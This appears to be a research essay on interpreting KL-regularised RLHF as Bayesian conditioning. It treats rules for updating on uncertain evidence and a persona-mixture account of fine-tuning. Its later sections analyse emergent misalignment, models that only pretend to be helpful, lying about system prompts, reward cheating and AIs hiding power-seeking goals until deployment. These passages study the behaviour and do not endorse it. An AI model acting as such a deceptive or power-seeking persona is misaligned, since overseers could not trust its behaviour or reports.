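Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the pretrained model is a prior, the reward supplies evidence, and the tuned model approximates the resulting posterior. On this account, the KL penalty in the tuning objective has a more basic role than stopping the optimiser from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

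Korbak and colleagues begin with tuning that has no penalty, where the best policy produces only the response or responses with the highest reward. They call this distribution collapse. Neither a perfect reward function nor a perfect search through the possible responses would prevent it. They concede that in translation or summarisation one may want only the single best output, but reply that even there a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor.

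### Deriving the optimum

For one prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

with both sums running over all responses y. Because r equals β log exp(r/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

The expression π_ref exp(r/β) does not usually add up to 1 over all responses. Let Z(x) be its sum. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

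π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and in terms of π* the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum. The derivation requires β to be positive and Z(x) to be finite, and Z(x) is finite whenever the reward has an upper bound.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reaches the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier, the textbook device for maximising under a constraint, here that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero shows that at the optimum the quantity

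r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

has the same value for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability to the first would raise the objective.

Suppose that, of the four answers about Paris, the acceptable ones have a reward of 1 and the others 0. At β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 7.39 for an acceptable answer and 1 for an unacceptable one, so Z is 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8, or 2.28. The optimum, π*, raises the probability of an acceptable answer from 0.20 to 0.65 and scores 0.412, against 0.384 for the Jeffrey update with a target of 0.8. Any other distribution scores lower than π* by exactly β times its divergence from π*.

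### Tuning as variational inference

The last formula for J turns a maximisation into a search for the nearest distribution, which statisticians call variational inference. When they can write down a posterior only up to a constant they cannot compute, they look for the closest member of a family of distributions they can handle. Z(x) is such a constant. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens, too many to sum over. Training doesn't need the sum, because β log Z(x) is the same for every candidate π.

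Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as a posterior by taking as evidence the event O that the model is optimal with respect to the reward. Once a constant is subtracted from the rewards so that none is above zero, O can be assigned probability exp(r(x, y)/β) given response y. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of y given O as π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), which is π*, and Z(x) is the prior probability of O. Since J(π)/β can never exceed log Z(x), J(π)/β is an evidence lower bound, and tuning raises it as far as the network allows.

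The objective involves two divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), measures how far the policy has moved from the prior, so it is zero at the start and usually grows during training. Variational inference minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which measures how far the policy still is from the posterior.

### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian account mainly because it separates two tasks. The first, modelling, is to choose a target distribution that describes the desired behaviour. The standard way is to exponentiate a reward, but there are others. If a dialogue system must never curse but may otherwise behave as before, the target can be obtained by ordinary conditioning of the prior on the absence of curses. This sets the probability of every text that contains a curse to 0 and rescales the rest.

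The second job, inference, is to produce samples from the target or from something close to it. Fine-tuning does this by changing the weights, but a developer could instead filter the pretrained model's output. In the Paris example with β at about 0.36, the factor exp(1/β) is 16, so the developer would keep every acceptable answer and keep each unacceptable one with probability 1/16. The surviving answers would follow π* exactly. They would make up a quarter of the samples, and 80 per cent of them would be acceptable.

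This equivalence is the best reason to take the conditioning view seriously, because it means that the distribution tuning aims for could be obtained by discarding some of the pretrained model's samples. The equivalence also helps distinguish two ways tuning can fail. If a tuned model flatters its users, and filtered samples from the pretrained model flatter them just as much, the problem is the target distribution. Otherwise, the problem is the training.

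Korbak and colleagues add what they call a double dissociation. Reinforcement learning without a divergence term produces degenerate models. Generative distributional control, which minimises divergence from a target but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, performs comparably to reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it approaches a target distribution, and that maximising reward is only another way of describing this. The argument shows that a target matters, but a good target distribution need not be a posterior.

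Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, applies the idea to pretraining. He compares several ways of using human preferences from the start, and the most successful trains the model to imitate internet text while literally conditioning on a score for how well each passage fits those preferences. According to the thesis, RLHF is a special case of matching a target distribution, which is strictly more general.

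The 2022 paper acknowledges that it offers little guidance on choosing β and doesn't explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in line with the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref). For exact optima, the square-root pattern follows from the formula, at least for small updates. If the rewards have standard deviation s under the reference, a slight tilt raises expected reward by about s × √(2 KL), and the relation is exact when the rewards follow a normal distribution. For the die whose average goes from 3.5 to 4.5, s is 1.71 and the divergence is 0.18, which gives a predicted gain of 1.02, close to the actual gain of 1. But the experiments tracked models during training, and a model on its way to one optimum need not pass through the optima for larger values of β.

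### Fan's unification and its experiments

Fan extends the account to most of what developers do with a pretrained model. He argues that each method first defines a target posterior and then fits a model to it. For supervised fine-tuning, the target is the distribution that produced the example responses. For in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, it is the Bayesian prediction of the next answer given those examples. For RLHF, it is π*.

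Reward-weighted fine-tuning links RLHF to supervised fine-tuning. It samples responses from the reference model and trains on them as if they were good examples, weighting each one by exp(r/β). Fan shows that this minimises KL(π* ‖ π). Only the term −Σ π*(y | x) log π(y | x) in that divergence depends on π, and substituting the formula for π* turns it into a weighted version of the usual loss on text from the reference model.

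The order of the arguments in the KL divergence affects what each method penalises. RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which averages under the tuned model, so it mainly penalises producing outputs that the target makes improbable. Reward-weighted fine-tuning reverses the order and averages under the target, so it mainly penalises leaving out outputs that the target makes likely. Both reach π* if the network can represent it exactly, but otherwise they settle on different approximations. Fan describes both as versions of one projection, which is correct about their shared target but overstates how similarly they fit it. Korbak and colleagues are more careful, noting that distributional control stops being reinforcement learning because it reverses the order.

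Fan tests the framework on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The first experiment compares the directions in which different algorithms push a 4-billion-parameter model, using cosine similarity on the last two layers of the network. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two of the algorithms, PPO and GRPO, are standard in reinforcement learning. PPO limits how far each step can change the policy, and GRPO scores each response against others to the same prompt. When the training samples came from a distribution anchored to the reference model, the similarity between PPO and GRPO was 1.000 on all three random seeds. Without the anchor, it fell to 0.107, 0.219 and 0.358.

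Reward-weighted fine-tuning produced updates in a different direction. Its similarity to GRPO was between 0.1 and 0.2 with the anchor, and 0.44, −0.48 and −0.43 without it. Fan replies that the framework equates targets and forms of update, not directions, and that fine-tuning learns from every token while the other two methods learn from one reward per response. The reply is consistent, but it means the experiment provides little evidence for or against the Bayesian reading. The two algorithms that agreed are closely related, so someone who thought of tuning purely as optimisation would also have expected them to agree.

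The second experiment concerns the overlap between prior and posterior. Weighted samples generally give less precise estimates than the same number of unweighted samples from the posterior. Statisticians estimate this loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w. When the update is conditioning on an event, the effective fraction of the samples equals the event's prior probability, so if acceptable answers have probability 0.001, 10,000 samples contain about ten useful ones. Fan infers that a model needs some supervised training before reward can guide it.

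He trained the 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, changing only the rules for generation. With a visible reasoning mode on and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the total reward was 3, and in 99.2 per cent of prompt groups every response got the same reward, leaving the model nothing to learn from in those groups. With that mode off and a limit of 2,048 tokens, the total rose to 181 and the share of such groups fell to 60 per cent. The checker could extract an answer from only 0.6 per cent of responses under the first rules, compared with 85 per cent under the second. Under the first rules, the model was presumably running out of space before it answered. The result shows that reward must vary for training to work, whichever theory of training is correct.

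The third experiment compared results on 256 problems, after training on a set of 2,000 with the help of a 14-billion-parameter teacher.

| Method | Correct out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 83 |
| Supervised warm-up only | 91 |
| GRPO | 97 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 100 |
| Reward-weighted distillation | 106 |

Fan estimates the gap between the reward-weighted method and its strongest rival at between −5.5 and +6.25 percentage points, and treats the methods as indistinguishable at this scale. The experiment, which used one seed, supports the practical claim that weighted supervised training toward the target is a workable alternative to reinforcement learning, but the argument for the Bayesian reading still depends on the algebra.

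### A Jeffrey update on classes of equal reward

The algebra also settles which of the older rules the optimum follows. Under π*, the density ratio of a response is exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). For a given prompt it depends on the response only through its reward, so responses with equal reward gain or lose by the same factor. Group the responses into classes by reward, and let C_s be the class with reward s. Probabilities inside each class stay in proportion, which is the rigidity that Jeffrey's rule requires, and the class as a whole gets the probability

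q_s = π_ref(C_s | x) exp(s/β) / Z(x).

Putting these values into Jeffrey's formula gives back π*. The optimum is therefore exactly a Jeffrey update on the partition into equal-reward classes.

How much this rules out depends on the size of the classes. A program that marks answers right or wrong creates two large classes, and the exact update can't change the relative probabilities of the right answers. A reward model that returns a real number may give hardly any two responses the same score. Most classes then contain only one response, and rigidity doesn't restrict the update within them.

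With a pass/fail reward, lowering β brings the update closer to ordinary conditioning. In the Paris example, the probability of an acceptable answer is 0.65 at β = 0.5, 0.80 at about 0.36, 0.974 at 0.2 and 0.9998 at 0.1. As β approaches zero, the probability of the unacceptable answers goes to zero, and the probabilities of the acceptable ones keep their ratio of three to one.

If β is exactly zero, every distribution over the acceptable answers has an expected reward of 1, even one that always gives the less common answer, so all of them are equally optimal. Even a tiny penalty selects the conditioned distribution from among these. With graded rewards, the limit as β approaches zero is the pretrained distribution conditioned on the answers with the highest reward. If there is only one such answer, the distribution collapses onto it, as Korbak and colleagues describe.

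### Soft evidence and Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's rule takes the new probabilities of the classes as its input, whereas in tuning they result from the rewards and β. In this respect tuning resembles the rule that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed for uncertain observations. Pearl's rule multiplies the prior by a factor that expresses the strength of the evidence and then rescales, so it is an update on soft evidence. (Terminology varies, and some authors use "soft evidence" for Jeffrey's kind of input.)

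*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) uses a medical test to show how much the rules' answers can differ. One person in a hundred has a disease. The test is positive for 90 per cent of people who have it and 5 per cent of those who don't. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. The rules give different probabilities of disease when someone reads the result in the dark and is 80 per cent sure that it was positive.

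Jeffrey's rule gives 12 per cent and Pearl's gives 3. Under Jeffrey's rule, 80 per cent is the new probability that the test was positive, all things considered, so the answer is 0.8 × 15 plus 0.2 × 0.1. Under Pearl's rule, the glimpse is evidence that favours a positive result by four to one. The prior probability of a positive result is only about 6 per cent, so quadrupling the odds raises it to only about 20 per cent. Jacobs suggests thinking of Jeffrey's rule as correction and Pearl's as improvement, but admits that this leaves it vague when to use which.

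In tuning, the difference appears when the same reward and β apply to prompts with different starting points. The middle column below shows the exact optimum for a pass/fail reward and a β of about 0.36.

| Probability of an acceptable answer before | After multiplying the odds by 16 | After Jeffrey's rule, target 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
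| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.993 | 0.8 |

The two columns agree only for a prior of 0.2. The tilt leaves acceptable answers rare on hard prompts and makes them nearly certain on easy ones, whereas a fixed target of 0.8 would worsen a model that already succeeds nine times in ten. A developer who wanted 80 per cent on every prompt would need a different β for each, including a negative β for the last prompt.

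For a single prompt, the optimum is both a Jeffrey update and a Pearl update. Jacobs proves that each rule can reproduce any result of the other, and credits the translations to Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche, whose *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (2003) compared the two methods. Dividing each cell's new probability by its old one turns a Jeffrey target into Pearl's factors. For a prior of 0.2 and a target of 0.8, the factors are 4 and 1/4, and their ratio is 16. For a prior of 0.5 and the same target, they are 1.6 and 0.4, and their ratio is 4. The translation therefore depends on the prior. Tuning with a single β follows Pearl's rule because it holds the factor fixed while the prior varies.

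A theorem in Jacobs (2021), *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, also supports this view. Updating by Pearl's rule never lowers the expected value of the factor it multiplies by, and the proof shows that the increase equals the factor's variance divided by its mean. In tuning, the factor is exp(r/β), so the exact update raises its expected value on every prompt where responses receive different rewards. Jeffrey's rule guarantees instead that the reasoner's predictions never end up further, in KL divergence, from the newly reported distribution. Neither rule always meets the other's guarantee.

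### Repeating and reordering the evidence

The order of updates can matter under Jeffrey's rule but not under Pearl's (*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, 2022). The rules also treat repeated evidence differently. In *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, Jacobs (2024) asked roughly 100 colleagues in AI and statistics to update a 5 per cent probability of disease after two positive tests and one negative. The test detects 90 per cent of cases and correctly clears 60 per cent of healthy people. Of the 17 who replied, several used Pearl's rule and nobody used Jeffrey's.

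Pearl's rule multiplies the three likelihoods together and lowers the probability to 4.3 per cent. Jeffrey's rule treats the tests as a report that two thirds of results are positive, and raises it to 7.3 per cent. If three more tests give the same results and the reasoner updates on all six together, Pearl's rule gives 3.6 per cent and Jeffrey's still gives 7.3 per cent.

Successive rounds of tuning accumulate as updates do under Pearl's rule, provided that each round takes the previous round's output as its reference. In the Paris example, a first round raises the probability of an acceptable answer from 0.2 to 0.8, and a second identical round raises it to 0.985. If the rounds use different rewards, their order does not affect the exact result. If the second round instead kept the original model as its reference and used only the new reward, its optimum would not depend on the first reward.

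Independent pieces of evidence should accumulate. But a second round of tuning on the same reward model brings no new judgements, and a careful Bayesian would not count the old ones twice. Nothing in the formula prevents this double counting. Developers are free to tune twice or to halve β in a single round, which has the same effect.

### Gibbs posteriors

In ordinary Bayesian inference the factor that multiplies the prior is a likelihood, the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true. A reward is a score, and exponentiating it doesn't turn it into the probability of any data. The best defence of treating exp(r/β) as a likelihood anyway comes from statisticians with other problems in mind. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, consider someone who wants to learn the median of a population. Bayes's rule would require a model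 of the whole population, although the median is only one number. They replace the model with a loss, a measure of how badly a candidate value θ fits an observation x. For a median the natural loss is the distance between the two. The update is

new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × exp(−w × loss(θ, x)),

where w sets the weight of the data against the prior. Statisticians call the result a Gibbs posterior or a generalised Bayesian posterior. When the loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood and w is 1, it is the ordinary posterior. With −r as the loss and 1/β as w, it is π*.

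Bissiri and colleagues argue that this is the only coherent way to update on a loss. They choose the new distribution by minimising expected loss plus a measure of distance from the prior, and they require that updating on two observations in turn give the same result as updating on both at once. Within a broad family of distance measures, only KL divergence meets this requirement.

They also apply the rule to information that has no data model. Suppose an expert says that θ is close to 0. Nobody can say how probable that remark was for each value of θ, so Bayes's rule can't be applied, but a loss of θ² can represent the advice. A reward for helpfulness is plausibly the same sort of information.

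The framework of Bissiri and colleagues doesn't fit tuning perfectly. Their prior expresses beliefs about which value minimises the expected loss. For tuning to match, π_ref(y | x) would have to be the probability that y is the best response to x, but pretraining makes it closer to the frequency with which y follows x. Their losses also add up over observations, so the posterior narrows as data arrive. In tuning, collecting twice as many comparisons makes a reward model more accurate but doesn't double r/β.

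The weight w needs its own justification because a loss can be in any units. Bissiri and colleagues offer several, such as choosing w so that the posterior's intervals match standard confidence intervals, or deciding how many observations the prior is worth. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, treat the free weight as a sign of a departure from ordinary Bayesian updating. They prove that a Gibbs posterior is an ordinary posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from scale and a term that depends on the data alone. The test is to sum exp(−w × loss) over all possible data. If the total differs between hypotheses, the loss does not correspond to any likelihood.

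In tuning, the test's result depends on what counts as the observation. For a pass/fail reward, a natural choice is the verdict of a fallible checker. Let the loss be 0 when the verdict matches the response's true status and 1 when it doesn't. The sum of exp(−loss/β) over the two possible verdicts is then 1 + exp(−1/β) for every response, so the test succeeds. At β of about 0.36, the optimum is a Bayesian's posterior over responses after a checker who is right 16 times in 17 calls the response acceptable. At β = 0.1, the checker would be wrong only about once in 22,000 verdicts.

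Tuning on graded rewards can nearly be treated as conditioning too, using the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a judge prefers y to some much better response b is close to exp(r(x, y) − r(x, b)). If n independent judges all preferred y, the probability would be that number to the power n, which matches the tilt with β = 1/n. So β = 0.1 corresponds to ten judges each preferring the response to a much better one, which is coherent but odd evidence that nobody collected.

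The event O that Korbak and colleagues use passes the test for any reward with an upper limit, because the probability that O is false can be defined as one minus the probability that it is true. But then O has no content beyond the reward, and critics object that a reward is not evidence of anything.

When no likelihood fits, McAlinn and Takanashi call the result a "decision posterior", meaning a rule for choosing at random that best balances expected loss against departure from a default. They justify KL divergence by an independence requirement much like Shore and Johnson's, that separate problems with separate losses should get separate solutions. They also show that an agent who ranked random choices by expected utility alone could always pick a single best option instead of randomising, which is the decision-theoretic version of distribution collapse. On this reading, π_ref is a default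 policy rather than a prior belief.

The two readings also differ over Z(x). In a belief posterior, Z(x) is the probability of the evidence, which statisticians compare across models to judge which one the data support. It has no fixed value in a decision posterior, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes Z(x) but not π*. Adding 1, for example, makes Z(x) 16 times as large when β is about 0.36. The Bradley-Terry model leaves this constant undetermined.

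## The view that tuning revises a belief about which character is speaking

Korbak and colleagues put the prior on responses, while a second account puts it on hypotheses about who is writing. A page of web text may come from a nurse, a novelist or a troll, and a good prediction of its next line depends on which of them wrote it. If a pretrained model has something like a probability for each kind of author, tuning could change its responses by changing those probabilities.

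On this view, the belief is about a proposition, such as "the assistant in this dialogue is honest". It also has a genuine likelihood, the probability that an author of a given kind would write a given response. The output-level account has only an exponentiated score in place of that likelihood.

### Conditioning a model of the world

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give the most general version in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They suppose that a pretrained model predicts the world as seen through a camera. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns events into web pages and web pages into training data. Given a prompt, the model infers which states of the world would probably have led to that text, and uses them to predict the text that follows. It can also infer earlier states from later events. For example, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow,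 the treasure is probably in the ground today.

One can condition such a model only on what its camera could record, such as a picture of a diamond in a vault, and not on the diamond actually being there. Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that a capable model simulates an author in isolation, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They take the hidden variable to be a whole situation that includes the author.

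A prompt conditions the model by fixing particular tokens, but many useful conditions, such as "the reply contains no factual error", apply to the whole reply and fix none of its words. Writing "The following reply contains no errors" in the prompt conditions only on the appearance of that sentence, and people write such sentences above faulty replies too. Hubinger and colleagues call conditions such as factual accuracy indirect, and see reinforcement learning as a flexible way to impose them, since a reward can define an acceptance test. In principle, a reward tilt can express any condition to which the pretrained model gives positive probability. Prompts are a special case in which the reward goes to certain tokens in certain positions and β approaches zero. In practice, the model has to meet the condition sometimes for training to reinforce it. A reply that opens with the prime factors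 of a very large number is easy to check, but a model may never produce one.

Tuning may not work this way. Hubinger and colleagues define the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" as the claim that RLHF produces a predictive model implementing a particular conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than, say, an agent that optimises for reward. They call it "plausible, but uncertain". A developer can try to choose a safer condition for a predictor, but changing the condition might not change what an agent pursues.

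Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. A model that predicts people needs machinery for predicting how they pursue goals, and training might keep that machinery, drop the rest of the simulated person, and use the machinery to choose the model's own outputs. Alternatively, the condition might be so complicated to encode that training more easily finds an agent that has a simple goal and works out for itself what earns reward. They expect a KL penalty, or pretraining data mixed into the tuning, to help prevent the first failure.

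### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, narrow the hidden variable to a character. They don't claim the idea is original, and they list Hubinger and colleagues among their predecessors. In their account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Chat software then presents each conversation as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the network continues the Assistant's lines. The pretrained distribution over personas contains rival hypotheses about this character, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Training on a response y to a prompt x raises the weight of the hypotheses on which the Assistant would have answered x with y, and lowers the weight of the others. Tuning ends with a posterior over Assistant personas, and the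 text of each conversation conditions it further.

The practical advice is to ask what sort of person would give each training response. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) confidential. "I do not have a system prompt" and "I cannot disclose my system prompt" both keep it confidential, so a reward for secrecy alone would score them equally. But the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

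Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does, or whether the network could have goals that belong to no character. They allow that tuning can teach new abilities. For example, no character in the pretraining data knew Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the network has to learn that the Assistant knows it. They don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent persona. A prompt with many examples of the Assistant granting harmful requests may be strong enough evidence to make it grant the next one. The network can also simulate the character badly, or stop simulating it, as when a request to repeat one word many times ends in text resembling the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues find the stricter thesis that fine-tuning simply is conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence.

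The theory also doesn't predict how coherent the persona that emerges from fine-tuning will be, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out.

### What a reward does to a mixture of personas

Let z stand for a persona, p(z | x) for its weight given the prompt, and π_z(y | x) for the probability that it would give response y. The pretrained model is then a mixture:

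π_ref(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) π_z(y | x), summed over personas z.

*R²A* (2026) writes the persona selection model in nearly this form, with an integral in place of the sum, and calls the two factors persona selection and persona realisation. It adds that the factors describe the model's behaviour and need not correspond to separate modules.

The exact optimum of the tuning objective multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β) and renormalises. To see what this does to the personas, let

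M_z(x) = Σ π_z(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over responses y,

which is the expected value of exp(r/β) when persona z is answering. Multiplying and dividing each term of the mixture by M_z(x) gives

π*(y | x) = Σ [p(z | x) M_z(x) / Z(x)] × [π_z(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / M_z(x)].

The first bracket is the persona's new weight, and the second is its new behaviour. So the optimum gives more weight to personas that tend to earn reward, and it also shifts each persona's own responses toward those with higher reward.

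Learning from demonstrations is simpler. If the Assistant is the same persona throughout, and the training data D consist of responses y₁ to y_n to prompts x₁ to x_n, Bayes's rule gives

p(z | D) ∝ p(z) × π_z(y₁ | x₁) × … × π_z(y_n | x_n).

In this formula, the weight on each persona changes while the personas themselves stay fixed. The persona selection model's account of a training episode relies on this formula, which suits supervised fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model samples the response itself, so the sample alone gives no evidence about the Assistant, and any evidence has to come from the reward.

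Neither formula allows for damage to the personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data can also degrade a network's ability to simulate distinct characters. No change in the weights on the personas would represent that damage.

### Three samples of insecure code

Suppose, using invented figures, that a pretrained model treats the Assistant as one of three personas. A helpful persona has a weight of 0.90 and writes insecure code with probability 0.01. For a careless persona, the weight is 0.09 and the probability is 0.2, and for a malicious one, the weight is 0.01 and the probability is 0.9. Overall, the model writes insecure code 3.6 per cent of the time.

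For the rows on reward below, insecure code earns 1 and secure code 0, and β is about 0.36, so that exp(1/β) is 16.

| Weights | Helpful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After one demonstration | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| After three demonstrations | 0.0001 | 0.090 | 0.910 |
| Reward tilt on one prompt | 0.672 | 0.234 | 0.094 |
| Reward tilt on three prompts, one shared persona | 0.036 | 0.153 | 0.810 |

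Carelessness is the leading explanation after one insecure sample but a poor one after three, because a careless programmer would produce three in a row with probability 0.008 and a malicious programmer with probability 0.729. After the third sample, the model writes insecure code 84 per cent of the time.

A reward on a single prompt multiplies the personas' weights by 1.15, 4 and 14.5 before rescaling. It also changes the personas' behaviour, raising the helpful persona's rate of insecure code from 0.01 to 0.14. Lowering β strengthens both effects. In the limit, every persona writes only insecure code, but the weights move no further than they would after one demonstration, which puts 0.25 on the malicious persona. An arbitrarily strong reward on one prompt therefore has the same effect as learning once, with certainty, that the code was insecure.

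Now suppose the prompt is a request for insecure code, perhaps for a security course. If all three personas comply with probability 0.95, three insecure samples multiply every persona's weight by 0.857. This factor cancels after normalisation, so the weights stay the same and the samples provide no evidence about character. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain inoculation prompting, in which developers keep an undesirable response in the training data but rewrite the prompt as a request for it, so that the behaviour is less likely to spread.

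The cancellation is fragile, however, because even a small difference in likelihood becomes decisive over a large data set. If the helpful persona complies with probability 0.8 and the others with 0.95, three samples lower its weight only from 0.90 to 0.84, but fifty lower it to less than 0.002. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that simple inoculation prompts that work in toy settings fail on more realistic examples of models cheating for reward, where only prompts close to the one that had generated the data were enough. Small differences in likelihood may be part of the reason.

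Double counting is a risk here too, since two passes over the same three samples might count them as six. If training gave each sample only a third of its proper weight, the three together would count as one, and the malicious persona's probability would end at 0.25. Quantitative predictions from the persona account therefore require knowing how much evidence each training step counts as, which the theory doesn't specify.

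### Prompts that tuning never covered

The tuning objective is an average over the training prompts. If the policy can be any function from prompts to distributions over responses, its distribution for one prompt doesn't constrain its distribution for another, so the objective can be maximised separately for each prompt. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) accordingly describes the exponential tilt as the "prompt-wise optimum over all policies". A prompt outside the training set contributes nothing to the average, so every distribution over responses to it is equally optimal, including the pretrained distribution and one that produces only gibberish.

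Adding a rule that untrained prompts keep their pretrained distributions would fit the spirit of minimal change, but tuning would then never generalise, and developers rely on it to do so.

A hidden variable that all prompts share does make predictions here. After training on data D, the response to a new prompt x′ has probability

Σ p(z | D) π_z(y | x′), summed over personas z,

if the new prompt carries no further information about the persona. Suppose the three personas give dangerous medical advice with probabilities 0.001, 0.01 and 0.5. Before tuning, the model gives it 0.7 per cent of the time. After three samples of insecure code, and no medical training at all, it does so 46 per cent of the time. Experimenters have found spillover of this general kind, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls this explanation of it the "inference" account.

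Sharing one persona across prompts is an additional assumption, and it accounts for most of the increase in the malicious persona's weight. The last two rows of the table use the same reward and the same β. If each prompt is solved separately, as the objective allows, the malicious persona gets a weight of 0.094 on each of three similar prompts. If one persona must answer all three, the factors multiply and it gets 0.81. The mixture formula alone doesn't determine which case applies. Any distribution can be split into components in endless ways, and the components are characters only if they behave recognisably from one prompt to the next.

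Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model whose components are known. They used supervised training on 1,500 transcripts to teach two characters, Alice and Bob, to Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model from Google. The transcripts used multiple-choice science questions, each of which could carry the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Both characters give their names, but Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, while Bob does the reverse. After this stage the model answered as each character about half the time.

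They then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. Its accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions differed only in their label. When they trained on B questions instead, the results were reversed, and the model came to answer as Bob. The same pattern appeared in other models, and with characters who differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese instead of in name.

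Both the output-level tilt and a shared persona predict the rise of Alice on A questions, so that result doesn't favour either account. The collapse on B questions favours the shared persona, which predicts it, while the exact prompt-wise optimum makes no prediction there. But Barzdukas and colleagues put the shared persona in by hand, with explicit names and labels. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can act on a persona the network already shares across prompts, but not how often pretraining produces one.

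In ordinary models the sharing may well be partial. *Physics of RL* includes this in a toy model, where increasing a pattern of reasoning in one training environment also increases it in others, by a presumably smaller amount. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models showed a persona inside and outside the training domain. The two rates often lay on a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts probabilities to positions on a bell curve. A shared variable would produce a regular relationship like this. But the slope for an unsafe persona was steeper when training changed only early layers of the network than when it changed later ones, and a posterior over characters cannot account for that difference by itself.

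### Characters that earn the same reward

Evidence can separate two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness might produce the condition "This is a very helpful AI", but equally "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" or "The following text is helpful". A reward for beautiful images might select a more beautiful world, a particular rater's taste, or a sycophant who wants the rater's approval.

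In the mixture formula, if two personas have the same M_z(x) on every training prompt, training doesn't change the ratio of their weights, however long it lasts. Suppose a sincerely helpful persona starts at 0.09, one that only pretends to be helpful starts at 0.001, and training eliminates all other personas. The sincere persona ends at about 0.989 and the pretender at about 0.011, so the odds are still 90 to 1, but the pretender is about eleven times as probable as before.

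Marks and colleagues describe a case where two different characters would say the same words. A developer trains a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn a well-informed character who lies about the Olympics. Or it might switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who is telling the truth. Only the first gives us a reason to expect lies on other subjects.

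The same problem arises when the hypotheses concern motives instead of characters. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that reinforcement learning would favour both an AI that pursues reward for its own sake and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds a third candidate, an AI with a mix of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded in training. All three may behave alike until deployment, where an AI that seeks long-term power has new opportunities that one attached to its training-time habits mostly lacks.

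More training data helps only if it includes prompts on which the candidates differ. Barzdukas and colleagues illustrate this with questions labelled by year. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 improved the model's answers for that year, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027. A further round on 2026 questions did not improve its answers for 2027.

When the data don't favor one hypothesis over another, a Bayesian keeps the prior odds, but plain reinforcement learning does not. Barzdukas and colleagues consider a mixture of fixed characters in which training without a KL penalty changes only the weights. The weights are a softmax of adjustable parameters (each parameter's exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials). They prove that gradient ascent drives the weight of every character with less than the highest expected reward to zero. In the insecure-code example,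 this would raise the malicious persona's weight to 1, whereas the exact tilt on a single prompt raises it only to 0.25 because it can also change how the other personas behave.

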